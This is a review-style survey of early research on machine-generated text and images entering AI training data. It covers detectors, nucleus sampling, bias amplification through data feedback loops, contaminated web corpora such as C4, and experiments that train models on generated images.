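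According to a footnote, OpenAI chose the 8 million pages by taking only those that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and only if the link had earned at least three points from other users' votes. OpenAI wanted better writing than Common Crawl offers. The same rule would have kept most machine-written spam out of a successor model's training data, but it would have let in any machine-written page that people liked.

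OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a much smaller version in February 2019 and ending with the full model in November. In May it published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's writing for each of eight combinations of model size and settings, so that researchers could study how to detect such text. With the last release, OpenAI reported that its detector caught about 95% of text from the largest model. The company did not consider this accurate enough to rely on the detector alone, and expected text from larger models to be harder to detect. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

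OpenAI's long report on the GPT-2 release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), covers misuse, web spam, detection and bias. Neither the report nor the two announcements mention that a later model might train on GPT-2's output. Someone at OpenAI may well have thought of it, since the company was going to need more web text.

Most of OpenAI's list is hard to prove wrong because it concerns what people could do with the model. Years without an incident don't refute such a claim, even though a single demonstration would confirm it. OpenAI's prediction that detection would get harder as models grew is easier to disprove. Researchers could train the same kind of detector on the output of successively larger models, and the prediction would be wrong if accuracy held steady or rose.

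### Grover and the missing rare words

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built the kind of system that OpenAI was worried about. Their model, Grover, writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. They wanted to study machine-written propaganda before it became common. They estimated that training their largest model had cost about $25,000, which a real propagandist could afford. Paid raters gave human-written propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's rewrites of it 2.42.

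The best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones 73% of the time. Grover, adapted as a detector, was 92% accurate, and Zellers and colleagues argued on that basis for releasing the model. But they had trained the detectors on 5,000 articles from the same generator whose text they were trying to detect. When they had between 16 and 256 such articles, and filled out the training set with articles from a smaller version of Grover, accuracy was about 78%. A developer who scrapes the web has a harder task, because the text may come from any number of generators that the developer has never seen.

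Detection was possible because of how language models choose words. At each point the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. If it samples from the whole list, it sometimes picks an odd word, which makes the next choice odder, and the text drifts from ordinary English as it gets longer. Zellers and colleagues therefore used nucleus sampling, in which the model ranks the words by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 96%, and samples only from those.

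This produces better prose, but it never includes a word from the last 4%. People use such words regularly. If the model's probabilities are about right for human writing, the chance that a human passage of *n* words contains none of them is

0.96ⁿ,

which is 1.7% for a passage of 100 words and practically zero for a full article. A detector that can tell where the cut-off lies can recognise machine text by what is missing.

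The same gap would affect a model trained on this text, because it would see no examples of the surprising word choices that nucleus sampling had cut off. This loss of the tails does not depend on small samples, since even a billion articles generated this way would lack those choices. Few words would disappear altogether, because a word that is unlikely in one sentence may be likely in another, but unusual uses of words would disappear. Zellers and colleagues had everything needed to make this argument in 2019, but the body of their paper does not make it, because they were thinking about a reader or a social network that has to judge whether an article is fake.

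Zellers and colleagues found machine-written text in the training data for their own model, Grover. The data consisted of 120 gigabytes of news from Common Crawl, and some of the sites in it, including American Banking News, published articles that software had produced by filling in templates. The researchers mention these articles as an example of machine-written news that is true, and remark that Grover could easily imitate them. They do not discuss whether training on them was good for Grover.

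The Grover paper's introduction calls machine-written fake news inevitable but gives no date, so that claim could be wrong only if such news never appeared. The paper's claim that the best generators are also the best detectors is much easier to challenge. The paper suggests that this claim might fail for a generator that does not write from left to right, because it might leave traces that Grover would miss.

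### A loop through promotions and training

In *Pretrained AI Models* (September 2019), Varshney, Keskar and Socher described a data feedback loop involving large pretrained models, which a developer trains once at great expense and other people adapt to their own purposes. They worried that a bias in one such model would spread to every product built on it, and that society would then change to fit the bias.

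Their main example is an employer who uses a model to suggest which staff to promote. A worker from a disadvantaged group who expects not to be recommended has less reason to learn new skills. The employer has less reason to pay for her training if the model predicts she will not benefit. She ends up with fewer skills than she would otherwise have had. The next training set records this, which makes the old prediction seem well supported when the model is retrained.

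This is performative prediction, so filtering out machine-made text would not help. The three authors worked at Salesforce, a business-software company, and had also helped to build CTRL, a text generator, that year. They knew about both generated text and feedback through training data, but the loop they described ran only through people's behaviour. They proposed that models be checked continually after release, as drug regulators watch for side effects.

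A researcher could test their prediction without waiting for the whole of society to change, by tracking the gap in training and promotion at firms that use such a model and at similar firms that do not. If the gap grew no faster at the firms using the model, even after several rounds of retraining, the theory would have failed in the case its authors chose.

### Google's detectors on 500 million pages

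In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google ran detectors for machine-written text on a random sample of 500 million English web pages from Common Crawl. They were looking for badly written pages and suspected that the detectors would find them.

The researchers relied mostly on the detector that OpenAI had released with GPT-2. It takes the opening of a page, up to 512 words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability that a machine wrote it. To test whether this estimate tracked writing quality, they picked 105 long pages, a third each from the bottom, middle and top of the range of scores. Two people rated each page as incomprehensible, poorly written or well written. The correlation between their ratings and the detector's scores was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An ordinary spam filter scored 0.45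 on the same pages. The filter was not a very strong comparison because it had been trained on emails, but the detector had not been trained on any examples labelled as good or bad writing.

The share of low-quality pages jumped at the beginning of 2019. Bahri and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation, that the technology for quickly generating realistic text had matured. GPT-2 is an unlikely cause because OpenAI didn't announce it until mid-February and at first released only a much smaller version. Other software might have been responsible, or the jump might have had nothing to do with text generators.

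When the researchers looked at pages from the top 0.01% of scores, they found four main kinds:

- text that had apparently gone from English into another language and back by machine translation
- websites selling essays to students
- pages stuffed with keywords to attract search engines
- pornographic sites with long paragraphs of hidden nonsense, probably for the same purpose

One of the paper's examples of bad writing inserts phrases about weight-loss products into a story involving a commander and two jars of sake. GPT-2 wrote better than that, and much of this material looks like the work of older, cruder methods. The researchers noted that even if some essays were machine-written, neural networks may not have produced them.

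A high score therefore did not show that a language model had written a page, or even that a machine had. The detector's errors make the scores nearly useless for estimating how much machine text the web contained. In Google's tests on equal numbers of human and machine texts, it correctly classified 85% of texts in the GPT-2 test and 82% in the Grover test. Suppose it misclassified 15% of human pages and 15% of machine pages, and machines had written 1% of the 500 million pages. It would correctly flag 4.25 million pages and wrongly flag about 74 million, so people would have written about 95% of the flagged pages. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more machine text.

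The opposite error matters more for training data. A well-written page from a good generator would tend to get a low score and count as high quality. As generators improved, the method would miss more of their output, and a real increase in machine text could look like an improvement in the quality of web pages.

Bahri and colleagues do not mention how these pages might affect later models. Their detector would still have been useful to a developer cleaning a training set, because it removes the worst text whether a person or a machine wrote it. Tracing how a sample of the 2019 pages was made could test the suggested explanation for that year's jump. If nearly all of them were keyword lists and old-fashioned machine translation, new text generators would not be the reason for the jump.

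### Stereotypes passed from model to model

In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big, partly because their training sets had grown so much. Google's BERT (2018) used 16 gigabytes of text, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used 570, and Google's Switch-C (2021) used 745. The paper covers the energy used in training, the difficulty of knowing what such large collections contain, and the habit of mistaking fluent text for understanding. Its remarks about models training on earlier models' output are in section 6.2, in a discussion of harm to people.

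"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that people with more power in society write more of the text on the web, so their views are overrepresented in training data. A model learns the associations in that text. Some are subtle, such as calling someone a "woman doctor" as though doctors were normally men, or describing a woman's account of sexism as a tantrum. The model then reproduces these associations and may amplify them. The paper warns that when people publish the output, the stereotypes reach more readers, as well as future models whose training sets "ingested the previous generation LM's output".

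The next paragraph makes a similar point about openly abusive language. A model that produces it adds to the amount on the web, and the next large dataset collected there may include it. Bender and colleagues had good evidence that models produce abusive text, from an experiment published the previous year, but they offered none about what happens when later models are trained on that text. The harms they go on to describe are all to people: distress for those the text insults, discrimination by those who believe it, and in the worst case violence.

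This statement about training data describes a mechanism and applies to models in general. It is not a prediction that later models would write worse or lose their range. A model could repeat more stereotypes than its predecessor while its grammar and knowledge stayed the same or improved. The mechanism overlaps somewhat with model collapse, because amplification pushes out viewpoints that were already rare in the data. But amplification works against particular groups, whereas small samples lose rare cases of every kind.

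Amplification also changes the reassuring result from performative prediction, that a steady supply of human text brings a model back to the human average. Suppose that people write "he" for a doctor 70% of the time, and that a model always overshoots its training data by five percentage points. Trained on human text alone, it writes "he" 75% of the time. If each new training set combines fresh human text with the current model's output, the figure settles at

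- about 75.6% if the model supplies a tenth of the data
- 80% if it supplies half
- 100% if it supplies nine-tenths.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the amplification of bias depends on the share of generated text. When the share is small, later generations add very little to the first model's bias. Bender and colleagues don't give a share or estimate how strong the amplification is.

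Researchers could test the claim about stereotypes by training one series of models, each partly on the previous model's output, and a second series only on human text, then counting the stereotyped sentences each series produces. If the first series did no worse, that would cast doubt on the idea that stereotypes build up from one generation to the next, though a defender could reply that the share of generated text had been too low. The remark that abusive language may enter the next collection is even harder to refute, because someone would have to show that none did.

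Bender and colleagues recommended that developers choose their data carefully and collect only as much as they can document, instead of taking everything on the web. This could keep models from being trained on their own output if the people choosing the data can recognise machine-written text or know where each document came from.

### Translated patents in C4

The same year, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined one such collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. It contains 365 million English pages and 156 billion words and punctuation marks, and Google had used it to train Switch-C and the earlier T5. C4 came from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, which its makers had filtered to leave only natural English. For example, they kept only lines that ended in proper punctuation, and removed pages with fewer than five sentences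 or with any word from a list of obscenities. None of their rules tested whether a person had written the page.

Google's patent search, patents.google.com, contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Google machine-translates foreign patents into English. C4 contains about 90,700 patents from the site, and about 9,600 of them, or 10.6%, came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, chiefly those of Japan, China and South Korea. Dodge and colleagues call this an upper bound on the translated patents, because some of these offices also accept an English version from the applicant. But the count leaves out some 6,700 patents from two international offices that accept several languages, and Google may have translated some of those too.

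Software had also converted many older patents from scanned pages into text. Such software misspells some words, leaves others out, and tends to repeat the same mistakes. Some documents in C4 had been altered by this software and then by a translation system before any language model was trained on them.

This is unusually reliable evidence of contamination, since it rests on Google's own description of the site rather than on a detector. But the 9,600 patents are only about one page in 38,000. Patents are long, but even at 10,000 words each they would make up only 0.06% of the text in C4. So few translated patents could hardly have harmed a general language model, and Dodge and colleagues do not suggest that they did. They looked for machine-written text only on this site, so they give no figure for the rest of the collection.

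It also provides little evidence about text from language models, because the snapshot dates from two months after GPT-2's announcement. GPT-3 was slightly more likely to have been trained on GPT-2's output. According to Dodge and colleagues, OpenAI took 60% of GPT-3's training data from Common Crawl snapshots covering 2016 to 2019, and some version of GPT-2 was publicly available for most of 2019. The data probably contained little GPT-2 text, and OpenAI did not release the full model until November.

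Dodge and colleagues wrote that as people made more use of text-generating models, web crawls "will increasingly contain data that was not written by humans", and elsewhere that the proportion of machine-generated text would probably keep rising. This was closer to a forecast than anything else in the debate up to then, because they predicted the direction of change in something that can in principle be counted, and wrote "will" where other authors had written "may". However, they gave no date or amount, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% over ten years would be enough to make the prediction true.

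To disprove the prediction, a researcher would need to show that the share of machine-generated text had not grown between Common Crawl snapshots taken several years apart. A detector might give a misleading answer, because it would miss text from better generators and the share would seem to fall. Counting pages whose publishers disclose that they used a machine, as Google does with patents, would avoid that problem but miss pages whose publishers do not disclose it.

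The study also shows why it is hard to remove harmful text with simple rules. The list of obscenities should have kept out some of the abusive language that worried Bender and colleagues, but it also removed harmless pages about medicine, law and same-sex relationships. By a program's estimates of dialect, it removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. The filter thus removed kinds of human writing that were already scarce while leaving in the machine-translated patents.

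Neither of these papers predicted that language models would get worse. Ghorbani and colleagues raised that possibility in their study of translation models the same year, but said only that it "might" happen. Refuting even a firmer version of that claim would require comparing two models of the same size trained on the same crawl, one of them after all the machine-written pages had been removed. No developer could have done this in 2021, because no detector was good enough to find those pages.

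## Taori and Hashimoto's model of data feedback, September 2022

Bender and colleagues had suggested that stereotypes could pass from one language model to the next, but did not estimate how much the stereotypes would grow. In September 2022, Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University published a formula for the maximum growth. They also ran the feedback loop on image and language models, and found that some biases barely grew while others came close to that maximum. They presented the work that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and published a revised version at another conference, ICML, in 2023.

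### The growing dataset

Taori and Hashimoto's main example is a model that tags photographs. Some people let the model tag the photos they post online, and others write the tags themselves. A developer later collects both kinds of photos and trains a new version of the model on them.

1. Train the first model on a set of human-labelled examples.
2. Add *m* new examples with human labels.
3. Add *k* new examples with labels from the current model.
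4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

The photographs always come from the same source, and the model supplies only labels. Nothing leaves the dataset, so generated data accumulates alongside human data instead of replacing it. This setting is narrower than performative prediction, in which people may react to a model in any way. The narrower setting allowed Taori and Hashimoto to test their theory on ordinary neural networks.

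Taori and Hashimoto tracked one number at a time, such as the share of people in photographs whom the model labels as female, and called it a bias metric. Bias amplification is the difference between the metric's value for human labels and its value for the model's labels on the same inputs, averaged over many runs. The metric can be anything a program can count, including quotation marks.

### Nurses and doctors

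Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women who work in healthcare, and nothing in the pictures shows whether they are doctors or nurses. People have tagged two-thirds of them as nurses. The most accurate model tags every such picture "nurse" and is right 67% of the time. If a developer then adds an equal number of these pictures tagged by the model, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%.

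A model could instead choose tags at random, picking "nurse" two-thirds of the time. The new pictures would then have the same mix of tags as the old ones, so the dataset would stay at 67% "nurse" however many the developer added. But this model would be right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3).

Both models have learned the same probabilities and differ only in how they use those probabilities to choose a tag, yet the more accurate model is the worse source of training data. Griffiths and Kalish had found a similar contrast in chains of language learners. Learners who picked the most probable language exaggerated a mild preference, while those who picked a language at random, in proportion to its probability, did not.

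### The limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto called the useful property of the second model consistent calibration, and Taori and Hashimoto renamed it uniform faithfulness in the 2023 version. A training method has this property, with error δ, if its models reproduce the bias of their training data to within δ on average. In symbols,

|E[φ(*x*, *y*) − φ(*x*, *f*(*x*))]| ≤ δ,

where φ is the bias metric, *x* an input, *y* its label in the data, *f*(*x*) the model's label, and E the average over examples, training sets and training runs. This must hold whatever labels the inputs carry, because feedback will change the labels. The model that picks tags at random has a δ of zero. The one that always picks the likelier tag is off by 33 percentage points when the mix is two to one, and by almost 50 when the mix is nearly even.

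The theorem also requires that the error does not increase as the dataset grows. Bias amplification then never exceeds

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ,

however many rounds there are. If people and the model label equal numbers of new examples, the limit is 2δ. If people label only one new example in ten, it is 10δ. A model that overshoots its training data by two points could thus end up four points from the human figure in the first case and 20 points in the second.

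The limit comes from a balance between the two kinds of new data. Let *b* be the gap between the dataset's bias and that of human labels. New human labels have no gap. The model's labels have a gap of at most *b* + δ, because the model copies the dataset's bias and adds its own error. The average gap in a new batch is therefore at most *k*(*b* + δ)/(*m* + *k*). The dataset stops getting worse when this bound equals *b*, which happens at *b* = *k*δ/*m*. A model trained on that dataset adds at most another δ, so its total gap is at most (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

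A model reaches the limit exactly if it always overshoots by the same amount in the same direction, like the one in the earlier example that wrote "he" for a doctor too often.

The bias may take a very long time to reach its limit, because old human data slows the change. A longer form of the theorem, which depends on the number of rounds, implies that with equal numbers of human and model labels, the dataset must grow about fourfold before its bias is halfway to the limit. With one human label in ten, it must grow about a thousandfold. The tenfold amplification in the second case is mathematically possible but unlikely for a dataset that is already the size of the web.

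### Experiments with images

The first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small pictures in ten classes. An image generator had made the pictures, and a classifier had supplied the labels that the experiment treated as human. Taori and Hashimoto adjusted the mix so that half of the pictures showed dogs, and measured how often the model predicted "dog". They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds.

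The share of pictures the model classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second because the dataset had become ten times as large, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have been right to keep retraining.

The researchers also tried training each new model on only 50,000 examples, drawn at random from everything collected so far. The bias grew more under this setup but stayed within the theorem's limit. The setup more closely resembles the situation of a developer who cannot train on all the available data.

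The effect was surprisingly small, given that the classifier always chose the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explained this with Nakkiran and Bansal's 2020 conjecture that a network which fits its training data perfectly tends to behave like a sampler when it is uncertain. In the hospital example, such a network would memorise the tag of every picture and then tag each new picture roughly as it had tagged the most similar old one, so it would still tag about two-thirds as nurses. Consistent with this, networks that the researchers trained too briefly to fit the data were less accurate and more biased towards dogs.

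The second experiment was much less reassuring. It used imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things, in which a model has to name the activity and say who is taking part. Earlier research had found that people labelled the cook as female in 67% of the cooking pictures, while a model trained on those labels did so in 84%. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female, with an average of 70%. They again added 5,000 pictures a round. (The 2022 version of the paper gives the starting set as 20,000 pictures and the 2023 version as 50,000.)

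The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled pictures "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models had labelled 80% of the new pictures, and to 95% when they had labelled half. The same model also exaggerated the opposite stereotype, as its figure fell below 10% in activities that people had labelled 31% female on average.

The theorem's limit was not useful as a number here, because with a starting error of 20 points it allows a rise to 100% even if people label half of the new data. But it correctly showed that this system could become much more biased, whereas the dog classifier could not. Most of the bias was present before any feedback. In the worse case, the final model exceeded the human figure by 27 points, and the first model accounted for 20 of them. A developer could have found most of the problem by testing the first model, without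 simulating any later ones.

### Beam search and sampling in language models

For the third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used 100,000 sentences from web pages, chosen to include many toxic ones. They cut each sentence in two and trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to complete it. They started with 20,000 sentences. In each round they added 1,000 with human endings and 4,000 with endings written by the model. The model's endings were at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

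They compared two ways of choosing the words. Beam search looks for the most probable ending by extending ten candidates at once and keeping the best. Nucleus sampling, which Grover also used, picks each word at random from the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. The researchers counted toxic endings with an automatic classifier, and also counted quotation marks because the model tended to repeat them.

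| Source of the endings | Quotation marks per ending, first model | After 13 rounds | Toxic endings, first model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Beam search, overfitted model | about 0.5 | 0.8 | about 19% | about 17% |

Human endings had 0.1 quotation marks on average, and 23% of the endings were toxic. Sampling was fairly stable on both measures, while beam search more than doubled an already large excess of quotation marks. Beam search also made the model less toxic. Few developers would object to lower toxicity, but it counts as amplification because the model moved further from the human figure.

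The growth in quotation marks under beam search exceeded the theorem's limit. By the longer formula, a starting gap of 2.4 should have grown to no more than about 4.7 in 13 rounds, but it grew to 5.6. This does not refute the theorem, because the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone. Beam search may overshoot by more once the training data is full of quotation marks, and δ has to cover that case too. A developer who estimates δ the same way may therefore get a limit that is too low.

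Beam search also strongly amplified repetition when the model wrote only 20% or 5% of the new endings. Toxicity was much less of a problem at those levels. Even a small share of generated text can therefore cause harm if the method that produced it is strongly biased.

The contrast between the two methods has only partly held up. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a harsher loop, in which generated text replaced the previous training data. They trained GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on Wikipedia passages, had each model write the second half of every passage, and trained the next model only on those halves. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, after nine such rounds.

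| How the model chose words | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 29 | 13 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Nucleus sampling | 49 | 22 |
| Sampling from all words | 59 | 15 |

Beam search damaged both models more than the other methods did. Sampling from the full list of words was almost harmless for SmolLM2, but it made GPT-2's text long-winded and incoherent. Sampling preserves the training distribution only if the model has learned it accurately, and GPT-2, the weaker model, probably rated words that made no sense as too likely. Excluding unlikely words removed many of these mistakes but made the text less varied.

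Drayson and colleagues also note that Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their language-model experiments. Those results therefore probably overstate the harm from training on the sampled text that chatbots usually produce.

### Overfitting as a remedy

Taori and Hashimoto then tried to stabilise beam search. If networks that fit their training data perfectly behave like samplers, a language model that fits its data more closely should amplify bias less. They trained the model for five times as many steps, with a learning rate ten times as high. This is normally a mistake because it causes overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and performs worse on other data.

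As the first table shows, the final model wrote 0.8 quotation marks per ending instead of 5.7. The researchers compared overfitting with an existing method from healthcare, discarding the examples the model was least confident about. Discarding 20% or more controlled the quotation marks about as well, but toxicity still drifted further from the human figure than it did with overfitting.

The remedy had serious drawbacks. Perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599. A score for how well the endings fitted their openings fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and the share of five-token sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. Nucleus sampling did better on all these measures, with a score of 0.29 and only 2% copied, and was also slightly more stable. The result is good evidence for the explanation, because Taori and Hashimoto predicted an odd effect and then found it, but most developers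 would do better to switch to sampling.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that people keep adding new data. If *m* is zero, (*m* + *k*)/*m* has no finite value and the limit disappears. Even then, keeping the old data would slow the gap's growth. The largest gap the researchers' equations allow would increase by about 0.7δ each time the dataset doubled, rather than by δ in every round, as it would if new data replaced the old.

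Accumulating data was enough by itself to limit the error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, because random errors partly cancel. A bias always acts in the same direction, so its contributions add up without limit even though they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Old data matters less if new human data keeps arriving. Suppose the developer discards all the data at the end of each round and collects a new batch with the same mix of human and model labels. Because the mix is unchanged, the limit is still (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ. But when one label in ten is human, the dataset gets halfway to that limit in about seven rounds, whereas a dataset that keeps its old data has to grow a thousandfold. The smaller training set may also make δ larger.

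Models may stay well below this limit. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained the original model on the latest version's output, with no new human data. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments where models wrote whole documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs.

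Roe and colleagues did find reliable growth when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. This training rewards the difference between the two sets of answers, so it pushes the model beyond its data instead of just teaching it to copy.

Taori and Hashimoto also assumed that the inputs never change. This is reasonable for photo tags, because an automatic tagger probably has little effect on what people photograph, but it is less reasonable for text. In their experiment, a person had written the beginning of every sentence, so the model could not change what the sentences were about. When a model writes a whole page or generates a picture, no part of the result comes from a person.

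The 2023 version lists further simplifications. The human data stays the same over the years, although new products and events change what people photograph and write about. The share of model-made examples is constant, although the release of ChatGPT might raise it quickly. All of the model's output goes online, although people usually post the outputs they like. There is only one model, whereas on the web one company's translations may end up in the training data of another company's image model.

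The theorem is also limited to the average over many runs. A tag that belongs to one picture in a thousand could vanish from most runs and become too common in a few, and its average frequency would still be correct. The theorem therefore covers systematic exaggeration but not the loss of rare cases through small samples, a problem that became central to the idea of model collapse the following year.

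### A prediction of harm and of stability

Taori and Hashimoto opened their 2022 paper by warning that the success of web datasets puts the usefulness of later ones at "potential risk", because models are starting to supply labels that people used to write. On its own, this would be a warning like those of the previous three years. They described a mechanism and a harm but, by writing "potential", didn't commit to how likely the harm was.

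In their theorem, Taori and Hashimoto specified the mix of data, the quantity to measure, how far it could move, and when the harm would not occur. A bias should stay small if the model reproduces the mix in its training data and people keep supplying a reasonable share of new examples. It may grow large if the model exaggerates that mix, as the imSitu model did from the start, or if human examples become scarce.

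Nobody else discussed so far had described both outcomes for web data in a way that an experiment could disprove. Developers could use the same result to weigh the benefit of newer data against the likely growth in bias. The 2023 version also suggests watermarks and better detectors to keep generated examples out of the training data.

Taori and Hashimoto did not predict which outcome would occur on the web, or when. They chose shares of 5% to 80% model-labelled data for their experiments without estimating the actual share on the web. A developer could use the theorem to work out what would happen at a given share, but in September 2022 nobody had measured that share for the web as a whole.

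## Hataya and colleagues' test with generated images, November 2022

In Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments, models supplied only the labels. Two months later, three researchers in Japan tested pictures that a model had generated from text written by people. In *Will Large-Scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) replaced part of two standard image collections with generated pictures, trained other models on the mixtures, and measured how much worse those models became. They compared the problem to a similar one in machine translation, citing Simard's experiment among others, and noted that few people had studied it with images.

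### Two million generated pictures

The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. They took their prompts from the two collections they wanted to imitate.

- ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. From prompts such as "A photo of African elephant", they generated 1,400 pictures for each category.
- COCO has 113,000 photographs of everyday scenes, each with five captions. They used every caption as a prompt, which gave 565,000 pictures.

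The results looked natural at first glance, although one elephant had two trunks.

They then replaced 20%, 40% or 80% of the real pictures, chosen at random, with generated ones, and also tried training sets that were entirely generated. A model trained on a mixture might perform worse simply because it was trained on fewer ImageNet photographs. To check for this, the researchers made matching mixtures with real photographs from elsewhere. They used WebVision, a collection made by searching Google and Flickr for ImageNet's category names, for ImageNet, and 32,000 captioned photographs from Flickr for COCO.

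### Results on four tasks

The researchers measured four abilities, always testing on real photographs.

- Classification: naming the category of a picture. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network.
- Captioning: describing a picture in words. The score, CIDEr, measures overlap with captions that people wrote.
- Self-supervised learning: a network learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The researchers then trained only a final layer to name categories, and measured its accuracy.
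- Image generation: a small generator learns to draw new pictures. Recall is roughly the share of real pictures that fall within the range of what it draws.

| Generated share of training pictures | Classification | Captioning | Self-supervised learning | Image generation (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.6% | 1.335 | 43.9% | 0.644 |
| 20% | 74.5% | 1.320 | 44.0% | 0.621 |
| 40% | 72.6% | 1.319 | 44.1% | 0.585 |
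| 80% | 65.3% | 1.279 | 42.5% | 0.490 |
| 100% | 15.7% | 1.000 | 38.8% | 0.364 |

Hataya and colleagues called the losses in classification accuracy marginal when generated images replaced up to 40% of ImageNet. At 80%, ResNet-50 lost 10.3 points, and two newer networks lost 8.8 and 10.0. Much of the loss was not specific to generated images, because ResNet-50 also lost 7.3 points when WebVision photographs replaced 80% of ImageNet. At 20%, generated images lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points more than WebVision photographs did.

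The difference was far larger when no ImageNet photographs remained. ResNet-50 scored 61.3% after training on WebVision alone and 15.7% after training on generated pictures alone. Ambiguous category names were part of the cause. "Titi" means a monkey in ImageNet, but it is also a name for people, plants and places, so Stable Diffusion generated a mixture of subjects. The network therefore learned the category partly from pictures of the wrong things, which is a different problem from a lack of variety.

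Captioning scores fell by only 4% when 80% of the pictures were generated. Pre-training probably limited the drop, since the captioning model already scored 0.838 before the researchers trained it further. Self-supervised learning showed no loss when 20% or 40% of the pictures were generated. At 80% it lost 1.4 points, less than the 3.0 it lost with the same share of WebVision photographs. But training on WebVision alone gave a score of 44.1%, higher than any mixture containing it, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

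Image generation was the only task in which a generative model was trained on another's output. The usual measure of quality, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the visual features of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. It improved from 14.9 to 11.0 as the share of generated images in the training data rose to 40%, and was still 12.5 at 80%. Precision, the share of the model's pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.67 to 0.80 at 80%. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real pictures the model covers, fell at every step. A developer who looked only at FID would have concluded that moderate contamination helped the model, and would have missed this loss of range.

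### Fewer kinds of picture

Hataya and colleagues suggested that generated pictures cover fewer modes, or distinct kinds of image, than real ones. For example, if Stable Diffusion usually generates elephants from the side in dry grass, a model trained on its pictures will have few examples of elephants in rivers or from behind. This would explain why precision rose as recall fell.

Their best evidence comes from training the small generator on a random fifth of ImageNet alone, which gave a recall of 0.646, about the same as with the full collection. When they filled the missing four-fifths with generated pictures, recall dropped to 0.490. The loss therefore came from adding generated pictures, not from having fewer real ones. This makes sense because a generator is trained to match the proportions in its training data. If one real picture in 1,000 showed an elephant in a river and no generated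 picture did, only one in 5,000 pictures in the mixture would show it.

The same kind of comparison gave different results for other tasks. Trained on only 5% of ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 44.7%. Filling the other 95% with generated pictures raised this to 52.1%, while using WebVision photographs instead raised it to 61.4%. For captioning, adding generated pictures lowered the model's score even when real ones were scarce, from 1.290 with 5% of COCO alone to 1.220.

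The researchers also tested their classifiers on two collections of unusual or difficult images in ImageNet's categories. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 30.0% when 80% of the training images were generated, but rose to 40.0% when 80% were WebVision photographs. On ImageNet-A, every mixture with generated pictures scored about 2%, close to the 1.8% for ImageNet alone, while the WebVision mixtures scored 3.6% to 5.0%. These results suggest that WebVision, unlike the generated pictures, added variety. The results are weaker evidence that generated pictures reduce variety, since a classifier that is worse overall would also do worse on unusual images.

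A month later, in *Fake it till you make it*, Alahari, Sarivildiz and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful. They trained classifiers entirely on Stable Diffusion's pictures of ImageNet categories. They too found that the pictures tended to look alike and that Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing for some names, such as butterflies for "papillon", a breed of dog. Adding a dictionary definition to the prompt reduced these mistakes.

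In a later version of that paper, they showed how much the results depend on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the generator follows its prompt. A high value makes the pictures fit the prompt better but also makes them more alike. Hataya and colleagues had used 7.5, the value in Stable Diffusion's own web application. In a test with 100 categories and only the category name as a prompt, lowering the scale from 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy on real photographs from 43% to 64%. This is good evidence that lack of variety caused the damage. It also means that part of the damage came from the setting rather than from a limit on what the generator could draw. But 7.5 was probably the more realistic choice for studying contamination of the web, because many people leave such settings at their defaults.

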